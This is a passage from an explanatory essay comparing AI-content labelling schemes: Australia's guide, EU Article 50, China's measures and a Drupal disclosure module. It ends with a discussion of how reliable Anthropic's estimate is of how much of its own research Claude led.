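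Of the three governments, Australia's comes closest to recommending grades. The National AI Centre's November 2025 guide puts content on a spectrum. AI-assisted content has had minor help, such as a spelling check. AI-enhanced content has had requested changes, such as substantial rewrites of a document. Fully AI-generated content comes from a simple action, such as a prompt, with little or no human oversight. The Australian Government's shorter web version, *Be clear about AI-generated content*, describes labels as visible text showing how much of the content AI created or changed.

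To choose a label under the guide, a business first considers how much harm the content could do, then how automated the process was, how much AI changed and whether AI could have changed the meaning. The last question matters because even a small edit, such as deleting the word "not", can reverse what a sentence means. Grammar corrections in a casual email may need no label, while medical images that AI has enhanced will probably need a label, metadata and a watermark.

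Its sample labels are plain phrases. A journalist who controls an article but includes some AI-written sections might label it "Article enhanced by AI", and a law firm might mark a contract "Initial draft generated by AI" for its own staff. The law firm's label is better than any number because colleagues can see from it which stage AI handled.

The National AI Centre also labels the guide itself, stating that it produced the guide "with AI assistance" and kept full review and editorial control. By the guide's definitions, that should mean minor help. Readers who don't know the definitions could think AI drafted half of it, and every reader has to rely on the Centre's own account.

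| Rules | Categories | What they sort by | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Label or no label, with three optional icons | Type of content and human review. For the icons, roughly what AI did | Law in force. Code and icons voluntary |
| China's Measures | Confirmed, possible and suspected | Evidence that AI made the content | In force |
| Australia's guide | Assisted, enhanced and fully generated | AI's involvement | Voluntary |

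None of these requires anyone to publish a grade, but a business that lies in one may face consequences. The National AI Centre points out that Australian consumer law requires businesses to be truthful and not deceptive, including when AI helped to create their content. A false "human-made" sticker on a greeting card could therefore be a misleading claim. For commercial works, this is the closest equivalent to a carmaker's liability for the level it assigns, but it does little about students or bloggers.

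### Nine grades and three icons

Some website owners will want more detail than the law requires. Drupal, a widely used free program for running websites, has an add-on module for AI disclosure with nine grades, each matched to an EU icon. Drupal's *Grades* orders them by "severity".

| Grade | Severity | EU icon | AI generated or altered the published content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0 | None | No |
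| Metadata picked by AI | 10 | None | No |
| Rated or scored by AI | 20 | AI | No |
| AI translated | 30 | AI modified | Yes |
| AI summarized | 40 | AI generated | Yes |
| Partly AI assisted | 50 | AI modified | Yes |
| AI assisted (human led) | 60 | AI modified | Yes |
| Autonomously AI generated | 70 | AI generated | Yes |
| AI deep fake | 80 | AI generated | Yes |

The icons don't follow the order of the grades. An AI summary gets "AI generated" at severity 40, while a page that AI helped with throughout gets the milder-sounding "AI modified" at 60. A reader who sees only the icons would rank the two pages in the opposite order from the module's scale. The top of the scale also switches from measuring how much AI did to measuring the risk of deception. A deepfake ranks above an autonomously generated article because it is more likely to deceive, though it is no more AI-generated.

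Drupal separates the grade from the legal question. The last column records a fact about the content, and the site's staff decide separately whether Article 50 requires a label. This seems wise because a grade can't show whether a text concerns the public interest or whether an editor reviewed it.

The module also guards against understatement by letting other software raise a page's grade automatically but never lower it. If an editor has marked a page "Partly AI assisted" and a translation tool then reports its work, the grade stays at 50. If a writing tool reports that it generated the page by itself, the grade rises to 70. This works only if the tool reports its work, so text pasted from a chatbot in another window does not raise the grade automatically. Site owners can also edit the severities, icons and wording, so the same grade can mean different things on different websites.

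### Measuring instead of assigning

If authors and vendors can't be trusted to assign levels, an alternative is to measure what AI did. Anthropic tried this on its own work, using its own models to produce the ratings. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

"Led" is a harder standard to meet than "wrote" or "contributed to". It concerns who directed the work, which most scales for texts leave out. Raters have to judge who led each piece, and the percentage depends on what they count. Suppose a team completes 100 pieces of work in a month, and Claude leads 26 that take an hour each while people lead 74 that take a day each. Claude leads 26% of the pieces but only about 4% of the working hours.

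Rater error also matters, and the February figure helps to show how large it could be. That figure was below 1%, which would have been very unlikely if the models had wrongly credited Claude with leading even 5% of the work that people led. So the models probably gave Claude very little false credit in February, provided they rated both months by the same rules. If they also gave it almost no false credit in August, but missed one in ten of the cases Claude led, the true August share would be about 29%.

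August's work may have been harder to judge, however. When Claude proposes most of the steps and a person makes one decisive choice in a corridor conversation, the written record will overstate Claude's role. If the models wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work people led, and still missed 10% of the work Claude led, the true share would be 20%. The rise since February is very large on either assumption, so the estimate is much better evidence of a trend than of the exact share.

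It would be weaker evidence in a comparison with another company, whose models might apply "led" differently. Models from the same company may also share blind spots with the model they rate. The company also has an interest in the answer, because it looks more advanced to investors if its model leads more of the research, and more in control to regulators if people lead more of it.

Outsiders could check the ratings by reading the records for a random sample of, say, 200 pieces of work and deciding who led each one, without seeing the models' ratings. A sample of that size would estimate the share to within about six percentage points, and the disagreements would show which kinds of work the models rate incorrectly.

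The same method could grade a single text. A model could compare the consultant's chat history with her finished report and calculate how much of the wording came from AI, probably more accurately than she could from memory. But Anthropic was rating work inside one company, where it could decide what to record, while the consultant's model would have only the chats she gave it.
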